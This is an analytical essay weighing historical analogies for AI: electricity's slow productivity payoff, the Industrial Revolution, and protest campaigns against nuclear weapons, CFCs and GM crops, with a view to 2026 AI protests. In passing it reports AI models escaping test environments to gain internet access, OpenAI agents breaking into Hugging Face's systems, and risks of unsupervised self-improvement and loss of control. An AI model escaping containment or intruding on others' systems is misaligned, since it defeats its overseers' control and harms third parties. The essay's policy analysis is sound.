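People who expect AI's effects to be gradual and governable usually compare it with electricity, relying on a history by the economist Paul David. In the 1980s American firms were buying computers in large numbers, yet productivity grew slowly. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) explained this by comparing computers with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current, which had also spread for decades before productivity improved much.

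### Forty years from power station to productivity

Thomas Edison demonstrated his light bulb in 1879, and central power stations were selling electricity within a few years. At the turn of the century, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3 per cent of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity's share of factory power was just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

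The gains in productivity came later still. Economists often measure them by the growth of total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not account for. In American manufacturing this growth was less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, and then more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. It sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so the cause must have been something that most factories had in common.

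The design of existing factories caused much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors initially used them to turn sections of the same shafting. This "group drive" left the rest of the factory as it was, and scrapping a working plant was rarely profitable. Electricity also stayed fairly expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional utilities brought the price down.

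The large gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor. They could then do without line shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and arrange machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output firms got from the same capital and labour.

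David and Wright attribute the surge only partly to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than they had been a decade earlier. This gave employers reason to get more out of each worker, and the investment boom of the 1920s let them build new plants in which to do it. On their account, the surge came from electrification and high wages, which had largely separate histories and happened to coincide.

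American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor, as David's comparison with computers suggested it might, though it slowed again after roughly a decade. Only two cases, with lags of 40 and 25 years, give some reason to expect a delay with AI too, but very little basis for saying how long it will be.

### Which causes of delay AI shares

The analogy between AI and electricity depends on whether the causes that held factories back are also present with AI. Calling AI a general-purpose technology does not show that they are, because economists have applied the label to technologies ranging from the waterwheel to the laser. David and Wright worry that "the concept may be getting out of hand".

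Some of the causes of electricity's delay are absent with AI. People don't need a new building to use a language model, which reaches them over existing internet connections on computers they already own and is often free to try. AI does need expensive new data centres, but its users don't have to build them. Other causes are still present. A hospital or a law firm has to decide which tasks to hand over, who will check the results and who is liable for mistakes, much as factories had to rearrange their machines for electricity. Electrification is therefore a reason to expect a delay with AI, though probably a shorter one.

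### The argument of *AI as Normal Technology*

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity as normal too, so the word does not mean unimportant.

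Their argument depends on separating stages that most talk of "AI progress" treats as one. The table pairs these stages with their electrical counterparts. Some of the AI examples come from Narayanan's slide presentation of the same title.

| Stage | Electricity | AI | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| capability | dynamo and motor | language model | cost, computing power, too few new ideas |
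| application | a motor designed for a machine tool | a code editor built on a language model | unreliability, safety testing, unwritten know-how |
| early adoption | motors turning the old shafts | individuals making simple apps | the time people need to change their habits |
| adaptation | factories rebuilt around the new motors | firms and professions reorganised around AI | the need for collective agreement and new laws |

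A capability can be far from a useful application. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because the practice happened on real roads. In medicine, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does not help a doctor who has not yet spotted the infection.

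People then take time to use an application heavily. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which amounts to assuming that AI makes those hours a quarter more productive.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's benefits and dangers both arrive mainly when people deploy it, and that governments therefore have time to respond sector by sector, as they did with earlier technologies. American steamboat, meatpacking and aviation companies once competed by neglecting safety. Regulation ended those races by making companies bear the cost of accidents. They exclude military AI from this argument because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures.

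David's history supports the claim that change will be gradual, but it has no bearing on whether people can govern the result. For that, the argument needs the steamboats, and their record is less comforting. Exploding boilers killed some 2,500 Americans between 1816 and 1848, and Congress did not pass an effective inspection law until 1852. Regulators could learn by trial and error because each explosion was a local disaster. The same method would not work for a danger whose first instance was catastrophic. (Whether anyone has managed to restrain a general-purpose technology itself, and not just its uses, is a separate question.)

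### Adoption in 2026

Businesses appear to be adopting AI faster than factories adopted electricity. The share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Census Bureau survey discussed in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and the economist Alex Tabarrok, in *AI and Employment*. That is about 6 points a year, while electricity's share of factory power rose by little more than 2 points a year between 1899 and 1919. The two measures are not equivalent, because a firm can count as a user if a few employees draft letters with AI, whereas the factory figures measured how much of the power came from electricity.

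Individuals have taken up AI much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in its first two months. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to their critics, plays down this growth by noting that a year later ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million. Growth then picked up again, and by October 2025 OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users. The guide argues more convincingly that user counts reveal little about what people do with ChatGPT. Almost a year after OpenAI released its slower but more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day.

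Revenue is a better guide to serious use, because people tend to pay for what they rely on. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). That is very fast growth for a company, but $20 billion is still less than a thousandth of American output.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the figure that fits the electrical analogy worst. Anthropic produced it itself, and lines of code are a crude measure of work. An AI company is also about the easiest place to adopt AI, because the staff know the tool well and computers can test much of the output automatically. Still, the company reorganised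 a central part of its work in little more than a year, so adaptation does not always take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all these figures, since they expect AI to spread at different speeds in different industries. It is harder to identify evidence that would count against their thesis. In their guide, they describe it as "almost tautological" to many readers, and add that a new breakthrough in capability should not make anyone more sceptical of it. They do suggest watching how fast people adopt AI for consequential tasks and whether developers achieve recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. In a footnote, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if developers achieve this loop.

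### Dangers that need no customers

The main objection to the analogy is that advanced AI might harm many people before it is widely adopted, whereas Edison's dynamos could not have done so from inside his workshop. A developer uses its own models before customers do, and a criminal with access to a capable model does not have to wait for hospitals and law firms to reorganise, so slow adoption by everyone else does not protect against harm from either.

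AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* bases its objection on recursive self-improvement. The group expects it to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce models so capable that the limits Narayanan and Kapoor list no longer apply. Anthropic, which is trying to build such systems, says that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that a slow start is compatible with either view and so doesn't show that AI belongs with earlier technologies.

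On self-improvement, the guide replies that the main bottlenecks lie outside the technology, so better technical design cannot remove them. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that faster model development alone does not remove these obstacles. This is convincing about economic growth, since a drug that a model designs in an afternoon must still go through clinical trials. It is much less convincing about a danger inside a laboratory, because regulators and cautious customers can slow a model's path to market but not its use on its developer's own computers.

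They propose countering misuse by placing defences where attacks arrive. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so most of the protection has to come from email filters and secure browsers. For biological weapons, the equivalent is screening orders for dangerous materials. Defenders can also use AI, for example to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

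Slow diffusion should ease worries about sudden unemployment, but it makes cyberattacks more worrying because defences have to spread too. The guide's own example of a slow institution is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. If organisations like that take decades to adopt AI, they will probably be slow to adopt defences against it, while an attacker can start as soon as a capable model is available.

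Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations will not trust an AI system with important decisions until it has performed reliably on smaller ones, so one that pursued unintended goals would be caught early. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be taken out of service the same day. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internals. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero.

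This reply assumes that people decide what an AI system can access. But the models that escaped from their test environments in 2026 got internet access without first showing that they behaved well. The lack of large-scale damage may mean that ordinary safeguards work, or only that these models were not capable of causing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control because they doubt AI will become much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This doesn't strictly contradict the prediction, because people often give to charity voluntarily, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out about an earlier experiment. Still, the prediction seems less likely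 to hold than it did in 2025.

### Wages and growth in the Industrial Revolution

Even if AI turns out to be a normal technology, that is not especially reassuring. The journalist Derek Thompson, summarising Narayanan and Kapoor, lists financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and an early period of "safety chaos" as normal for a new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and inequality, and helped give rise to Marxism. They think such harms deserve more attention than catastrophes.

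The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in 2009 that output per worker in Britain rose by 37 per cent between 1800 and 1840, while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Historians disagree about the wage figures, but most accept that ordinary workers waited a long time to share in the gains. Wages caught up later in the century, too late to help people who had started work in 1800.

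American factory workers in the 1920s did much better than workers in early industrial Britain, although their employers were also adopting a general-purpose technology. According to David and Wright, the end of mass immigration had made American labour scarce, whereas early industrial Britain had a fast-growing population and plenty of people looking for work. Wages may therefore depend on the scarcity of labour rather than the kind of technology. If AI can do much of what workers do, it will make their labour less scarce, and early industrial Britain will be the better analogue.

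The Industrial Revolution also changed the rate of economic growth. For centuries before it, British income per head grew by perhaps 0.2 per cent a year, which meant doubling in about 350 years. In the nineteenth century it grew by about 1 per cent a year, which meant doubling in about 70. An economist in 1750 who took all earlier history as the reference class would have forecast continued near-stagnation and been badly wrong. People who say that new technologies always take decades to matter mostly choose cases from after this change.

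The economist Robin Hanson carried this reasoning much further. He estimated that the world economy doubled roughly every thousand years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of the same proportion would cut the doubling time to about three months. Two or three growth rates are far too few to establish a pattern, and Hanson's figures for early history are rough. But anyone who cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for gradual change has to explain why its most important feature, the break in growth, should not also be a precedent.

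Narayanan and Kapoor partly avoid the problem by limiting how far ahead they look. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They likewise do not try to describe what comes after the advanced AI they have in mind. That limit is sensible for a forecast, but it leaves out the period that most worries many people who fear superintelligence.

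### Combining the industrial and nuclear analogies

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) draws on both reassuring and frightening histories. He compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and with the past fifty years of computing for its continuity with earlier products. He expects AI to be "governable in its median effects, but potentially singular in its tail risks", meaning that the likely outcomes are manageable but an unlikely one could overwhelm every institution.

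This forecast rules out almost nothing, because it counts a smooth next twenty years as the median outcome and disaster as the tail. Makrehchi also observes that societies have absorbed every past upheaval into new institutions. That is less reassuring than it sounds, since his list includes the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's population.

He does propose five tests of whether AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies, and these come closer to a prediction.

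| Test | Sign of continuity | Sign of a break |
|---|---|---|
| forecasting | simple trends keep predicting performance | they fail abruptly across many fields |
| self-improvement | people oversee the improvement of AI | systems materially improve themselves without oversight |
| governance | audits and incident reports reduce harm | harm grows faster than oversight |
| resources | computing, energy and data limit progress | those limits disappear |
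| absorption | jobs, schools and laws adapt within years | change overwhelms them within months |

None of the tests includes a number or a date. Code that Claude writes would count as continuity on the self-improvement test, however large its share becomes, as long as a human supervises. The forecasting test can also give the wrong answer, because it would count explosive but smooth growth in capabilities as continuity and a sudden stall in progress as a break. The governance test could become a proper prediction if someone specified, for instance, that serious incidents per million users will fall within two years of compulsory audits.

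Combining the analogies also leads to conflicting advice. Makrehchi recommends export controls because the nuclear analogy supports keeping dangerous models in few hands, but he also recommends open standards and open formats because the industrial analogy supports spreading power widely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such policies can undermine each other, because restricting powerful AI to a few companies concentrates power, while releasing it openly could let a dangerous system loose. A government deciding whether to allow the open release of a model that can both repair and attack software would have to choose between restriction and openness, and Makrehchi's lenses provide no way to make that choice.

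## Protest movements as analogues for restraining AI

If AI is like electricity, nobody should expect to hold it back for long. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, extends this point to general-purpose technologies as a whole in *The Coming Wave* (2023), arguing that for them "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire had no Turkish printing press until 1727, Japan's rulers shut out most of the world for more than two centuries, and imperial China refused British manufactures, but all of them eventually gave way. Suleyman allows one partial exception, nuclear weapons, which are extremely hard to build. He concludes that slowing AI down is not an option and proposes a huge programme of safety research instead.

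Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, replies that people can delay a technology for a long time even if it spreads eventually. Japan held out for many generations. People who want to pause AI development mostly want time to make it safe, and many would be happy with a ten-year delay.

Charlie Harrison, who discloses that he has taken part in several AI protests, also thinks electricity is the wrong comparison. He argues that tinkerers such as Benjamin Franklin and Alexander Graham Bell developed the earlier technologies without large companies or arms races. The most advanced AI is being built by a few very rich companies while the United States and China compete. His history is oversimplified, since Edison and Westinghouse both had large electrical companies by 1890. But he is right that the chance of restraining a technology depends on who is developing it and why. It still matters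 whether the technology is general-purpose, because customers in many fields will then object to losing it.

### Harrison's criteria

Harrison looks for technologies with similar drivers, and for campaigners with similar reasons for wanting restraint. On what drove development, he asks:

- who developed the technology: companies, governments, universities or individuals
- what intellectual value it had for researchers
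- what strategic value it had for states
- what commercial value it had, and how much lobbying power its makers had
- what value it had for the public, and whether giving it up would cost citizens personally

On the reasons for restraint, he asks:

- whether people saw risks in the present or in the future
- whether they thought the technology could cause a catastrophe
- whether there had been a clear "warning shot", an event that demonstrated its destructive potential
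- whether it offered the public significant benefits

By these criteria, the Luddites are a poor match for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced models. The Luddites feared for their jobs, whereas PauseAI's members mainly fear a future catastrophe.

Harrison also wanted cases in which protest might have helped, and he counts open letters and public advocacy as protest. Because he picked technologies that people had restrained, his cases can show that restraint is possible but not how often campaigns succeed.

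### His cases and estimates

| Technology | Outcome | Difference protest made, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| geoengineering | Harvard's SCoPEx experiment cancelled | 30–60 |
| geoengineering | Britain's SPICE experiment cancelled | 10–30 |
| nuclear weapons | Kazakhstan gives them up, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| nuclear weapons | Sweden abandons its programme, late 1960s | 1–15 |
| nuclear weapons | President Reagan turns towards arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
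| nuclear weapons | the treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| nuclear power | Germany phases it out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| fossil fuels | Britain tightens its climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| CFCs | national bans, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| CFCs | stricter international rules, from 1990 | 1–10 |
| genetically modified crops | Europe stops approving new ones, late 1990s | 30–50 |

Each figure is the probability of the outcome with the protests minus the probability without them. If Germany had a 50 per cent chance of giving up nuclear power without any protest and a 70 per cent chance with it, protest made a difference of 20 percentage points. The percentages are Harrison's judgements, and he spent only two to four hours on most of these cases and warns that he may have missed important facts. His range of 1 to 15 points for Sweden means that protest may have helped a little.

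Harrison's highest estimates of protest influence are mostly for outcomes that required little immediate action. In 2019, after Extinction Rebellion had blocked streets in London, the British government promised to reach net zero emissions by 2050. Harrison thinks the protests brought that promise forward by one to three years, but the promise did not itself close any power stations.

Harvard also had little to lose by giving up SCoPEx, a university project to study whether reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. In 2021 the researchers planned a trial flight in Sweden that would not release any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, published a letter against it. About a month later Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold, and it never took place. Harrison gives protest less credit for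 the end of SPICE, a similar British project, because its scientists were also worried that some of its engineers had applied for a related patent. He accepts that universities are probably more sensitive to public pressure than companies that have invested billions in AI.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of whether protest can restrain a technology. In Kazakhstan, then part of the Soviet Union, a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests scheduled for 1989. The test site closed two years later. Kazakhstan inherited a large arsenal at independence, and American money and diplomacy did much to persuade its government to give it up. Cost and doubts about whether a small arsenal would deter anyone influenced Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons, but the governing Social Democrats also risked splitting their party if they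 went ahead. Domestic opinion can therefore have some influence even on decisions about weapons. However, neither country was competing to lead the world in nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China are roughly in that position in AI.

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is a closer analogue. It called for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, collected several million signatures, and won referendums in nine states. Reagan first suggested that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters and later told them "I'm with you". In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Because he said this privately, it is better evidence of the campaign's influence than his public statements. But the freeze never happened, and treaties to reduce nuclear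 weapons came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow, which the campaign did not bring about.

AI campaigners like to cite the superpowers' agreement in the 1960s to ban nuclear tests above ground. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, cites it in *A future worth fighting for* against the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. The ban is a fair counterexample to the claim that rivals never stop doing something dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that they can stop a race, because both sides kept testing underground for decades.

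Germany's decision to give up nuclear power cost companies a great deal. The Green party, which grew out of the anti-nuclear movement, entered government in 1998 and helped to agree a slow phase-out. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the life of the reactors, a decision worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, mass protests broke out and the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections, and she reversed the decision. The last reactors closed in April 2023, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices. The campaigners had a disaster to point to and a party that could take votes from the government.

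CFCs, the chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are the usual example of successful international restraint. Environmental groups publicised the 1974 discovery that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and the first American ban followed in 1977. Governments agreed to large worldwide cuts in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. By then the manufacturer DuPont expected to profit from selling substitutes. The United States also stood to gain even if it acted alone, because cuts costing it $21 billion would prevent skin cancer deaths valued at about $3.5 trillion. AI companies have no substitute to sell in place of their best models, and neither the American nor the Chinese government behaves as though it would gain by stopping alone.

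For both CFCs and the American freeze campaign, Harrison separately estimates how much protest influenced one country's actions and how much it influenced the later international agreement. Both times, his estimate is lower for the international agreement. This is discouraging for AI campaigners, many of whom want an international treaty.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

For *Go Mobilize*, Harrison studied one case much more closely, spending 70 to 80 hours on the European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops and surveying six expert historians. He chose GM crops because powerful companies were promoting them as revolutionary and profitable, and because, like AI in 2023, they had not caused a disaster comparable to Fukushima.

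For years few Europeans cared about GM crops. Scientists produced the first GM plant in 1982, and Europe had essentially no rules about them until 1990, although activists had been asking for rules throughout the 1980s. Public attitudes changed in 1996, when GM crops arrived in Europe in the same month that mad cow disease became a crisis. The following February, scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Neither event had anything to do with GM food, but newspaper coverage of GM food grew and became more hostile, and campaigners took advantage of it. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece.

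Governments responded quickly, and from 1997 many banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. Friends of the Earth pressured supermarkets with leaflets and media campaigns. The British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other major chains had followed by the spring of 1999. In June 1999, five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, which was enough to hold up approvals across the Union for several years. The effects lasted much longer, and by 2018 farmers in Europe were growing GM crops on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

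Very few people protested against GM crops in the late 1990s, and Harrison found no demonstration that drew tens of thousands. Small groups dressed as superheroes got attention by taking over the offices of Monsanto, a leading seed company. Others destroyed test fields to make research more expensive, and European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998 but still lost the dispute over GM crops.

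Circumstances helped the campaigners a lot. Green parties sat in several governments. National governments could impose their own bans, and a few of them together could block the rest. Shoppers would hardly notice the loss of GM food, because it was at best slightly cheaper. GM crops also had little strategic importance, so European ministers did not have to worry that rejecting them would let China become the dominant world power.

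AI campaigners lack most of these advantages. A company that dislikes California's rules can move to Texas. Many people use AI every day and would miss it, though a pause on new models might leave the existing ones available. Harrison also doubted that a boycott could stop AI companies, because they were not building models for short-term profit. OpenAI, for example, lost $540 million in 2022. That argument is weaker now that AI companies have large computing bills to cover from future revenue. A boycott by large business customers could hurt them, but it would be much harder to organise than handing out leaflets outside a supermarket.

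One of his reasons for optimism no longer holds. In 2023 he judged that the biotechnology lobby had probably been stronger than the AI lobby was then, citing more than $140 million of American biotechnology lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that a single network of pro-AI political groups launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

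The lack of political allies, which he considered the most serious obstacle, has eased a little. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban data centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. But they are in opposition, whereas Europe's Greens could vote on GM crops as members of governments.

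The anti-GM campaign succeeded even though, as Harrison acknowledges, the scientific consensus is that GM crops are safe. So the case is evidence that public fear can restrain a technology whether or not the fear is justified. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, which comes from the AI industry, argues that oil companies spread exaggerated fears of nuclear power, and that these fears held back its development and led to millions of premature deaths. If oil companies were responsible for much of this, the protesters deserve less credit than Harrison gives them. Either way, a mistaken campaign can succeed, so people who cite the anti-nuclear movement as a model for AI have to argue separately that AI is dangerous.

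### How American environmentalism became partisan

Even a popular movement can lose one party's support. In the 1980s environmentalism had support in both American parties, but it is now among the country's most partisan issues. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* attributes this partly to environmentalists' decision to ally themselves with Al Gore as he rose from Congress to the vice-presidency, while neglecting to build similar alliances with rising Republicans.

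Environmental groups and their allies lost two important fights over badly designed proposals. The BTU tax proposed in 1993 would have taxed energy rather than greenhouse gas emissions, with exemptions for favoured industries. Newt Gingrich's Republicans campaigned against it and won the House of Representatives. In 1997 the Clinton administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty whose terms the Senate had already rejected. Environmental groups also took positions on unrelated issues that divided the parties. And as they shifted their attention from local problems such as smog in Los Angeles to the global climate, they lost chances to form local partnerships across party lines.

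AI Impacts considers fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more blameworthy, but notes that as late as 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism. It advises AI campaigners to find allies in both parties, stay out of other disputes, and avoid proposing flawed laws that will not pass.

This is sensible advice, though it rests on one movement, as AI Impacts admits. American parties also diverged on guns, immigration and abortion in the same decades, which suggests that environmentalists had less control over whether their issue became partisan than this history implies. AI Impacts replies that the environment remained a bipartisan issue in some European and East Asian democracies. But those countries have different party systems, so their experience is weak evidence that American environmentalists could have kept the issue bipartisan.

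AI campaigners have drawn lessons from the climate movement. De Simone told Transformer that they must avoid polarisation "at all costs", and that they should not trust the industry, since oil companies such as Exxon lied about the effects of fossil fuels. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, thinks the climate movement benefited from having many kinds of groups that used different tactics but shared the goal of slowing and reversing global warming.

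*Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner's 2026 essay, adds that climate advocates relied too long on scientific facts and frightening forecasts, which left many people in denial or feeling helpless, and that describing concrete effects on daily life worked better. It cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 per cent of people were worried about job losses and only 27 per cent about AI that escapes human control. It also points out that AI could be easier to restrain because a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, while climate change has billions of emitters. But AI may be harder to restrain in another respect, because some people expect it to help cure cancer, a benefit nobody claimed for fossil fuels.

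Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the example of the British campaign against slavery, which changed public opinion quickly although slavery was deeply embedded in the economy. Campaigners formed a committee in 1787, and Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Slavery itself continued in the empire for another three decades. If Miller expects superintelligence within a few years, as many in his movement do, the campaign is a poor guide to what he can achieve in time.

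### Whether to build a mass movement

Some people who worry about AI think campaigners should not copy past protest movements. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that a mass movement would do more harm than good. His case depends mostly on how a movement for AI safety would differ from successful ones. The five traits that describe how AI developers are organised do not cover these differences, which concern the campaigners.

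Leicht first argues that a movement needs a demand that stays the same for years, as "no GM crops" did, whereas the policies that would make AI safer keep changing with the technology. A movement built in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Campaigners can reply that "pause" or "freeze" does not name a threshold, and that supporters of the nuclear freeze did not have to draft the treaty. That works as a slogan, but Leicht worries that politicians will respond to a vague demand with a law that satisfies the public and does little for safety, and a vaguer slogan makes this easier.

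Successful movements also won victories that their members could see. Kazakh protesters could count cancelled tests, and British shoppers could read food labels. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and still check whether fewer people die. Campaigners against AI cannot see a fall in the risk of extinction, and some apparent victories might increase that risk, such as when a company stops releasing its best models to the public but continues to use them internally.

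The most obvious way round this problem is a ban on building data centres, which would be visible. But a company can train the same model in another state or country, so many partial victories over AI would only move the work elsewhere. A partial victory over GM crops was worth something by itself. When France banned a GM crop, that crop stayed out of French fields even if farmers in Iowa grew it.

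Leicht's remaining objections are that, to grow, a movement would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, inequality or technology companies in general, and that their concerns could take it over. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that the two sides cannot agree about some issues, such as the water use of data centres. Rogers thinks such critics underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects. PauseAI US will admit anyone who accepts its proposed solutions, whatever their reasons. The anti-GM coalition worked similarly. Farmers, consumer groups and religious organisations had different objections to GM crops, but a ban answered all of them.

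Leicht also fears that a movement with wealthy funders would make real public concern look fake. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he thinks senators did so because they believed the opposition was genuine. If donors had organised the opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it. He is right that opponents will make this accusation, but it is much less clear that legislators believe it. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) made the accusation about protests in San Francisco, outside an OpenAI office in Bellevue and in Poland.

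Finally, Leicht worries that the public will blame respectable organisations for the behaviour of extreme ones. Social Change Lab's research on Insulate Britain suggests that extreme groups can instead help moderate ones. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was very unpopular, but it drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won real changes in policy. Leicht accepts that this can happen when people see the moderates as clearly separate, but he doubts they would in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both. He prefers small organisations with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

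### The protests of 2026

By the autumn of 2026 campaigners had begun to build the kind of movement Leicht warned against. On 20 October people protested in more than 50 American cities, according to UA.News' *Протесты против развития ИИ прошли в более чем 50 городах США*, which relays a France 24 report. The organisers' page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists partners including the climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March, the union National Nurses United, and Stop the AI Race, which campaigns against superintelligence. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause* describes the national demand as a pause in new AI development until the public has more say, a share of the economic benefits and stronger safety protections.

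Local organisers had other concerns. Students at Florida A&M were mainly worried about surveillance. In Colorado, Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* describes a student organiser who talked about cheating in exams, the climate and jobs for programmers, and another organiser who wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. The head of the Massachusetts teachers' union, quoted in Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026), asked for "educators, not ed-tech".

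This is some evidence for Leicht's fear of capture, though the word "freeze" did unite the coalition for a day. The coalition will face a serious test if Congress offers something that satisfies one part of it, such as job protection, but doesn't restrict the training of more powerful models. The partners include several progressive groups and no obviously conservative ones, and AI Impacts thinks environmentalism went wrong in the same way. Conservative partners would be available, since Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn led the opposition to the ban on state AI laws.

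Protests with a narrower demand were much smaller. In mid-November about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, according to an AFP report in Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*. They wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet the following week, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. MIRI had proposed a draft agreement in May, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that hundreds marched to Downing Street with PauseAI UK on 21 November. A London march in February had drawn just over 300.

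The London marchers could cite something close to a warning shot. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* connects the demonstration with an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Notes from the other existential risk* doubts that such events achieve much alone. It observes that Hurricane Sandy and the 2022 floods in Pakistan produced no change in proportion to the problem, and that people soon explained away the Hugging Face attack as a test with the safeguards switched off. On this view, a crisis leads to change only when policies are ready to adopt and a movement is strong enough to keep up the pressure. Fukushima fits this pattern because Germany had a plan for leaving nuclear power and a Green party to insist on it.

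AI campaigners have sympathisers inside the companies, an advantage that opponents of GM crops lacked. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video, and within months Google announced that it would not renew the contract. "Pacing the Frontier", the AI employees' letter of 2026, draws on the same kind of influence. But Google could drop one contract and carry on with its business, whereas a company that slows the development of its best models falls behind its rivals. Employees would probably have to persuade several companies at once, and staff in San Francisco have no influence over laboratories in China.

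Harrison's study of GM crops shows that a few hundred committed people can be enough to restrain a technology when a supermarket or a single government can act alone. An AI treaty between the United States and China is closer to what the nuclear freeze campaign wanted, which had millions of signatures behind it.

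## Violent opposition to technology as an analogue

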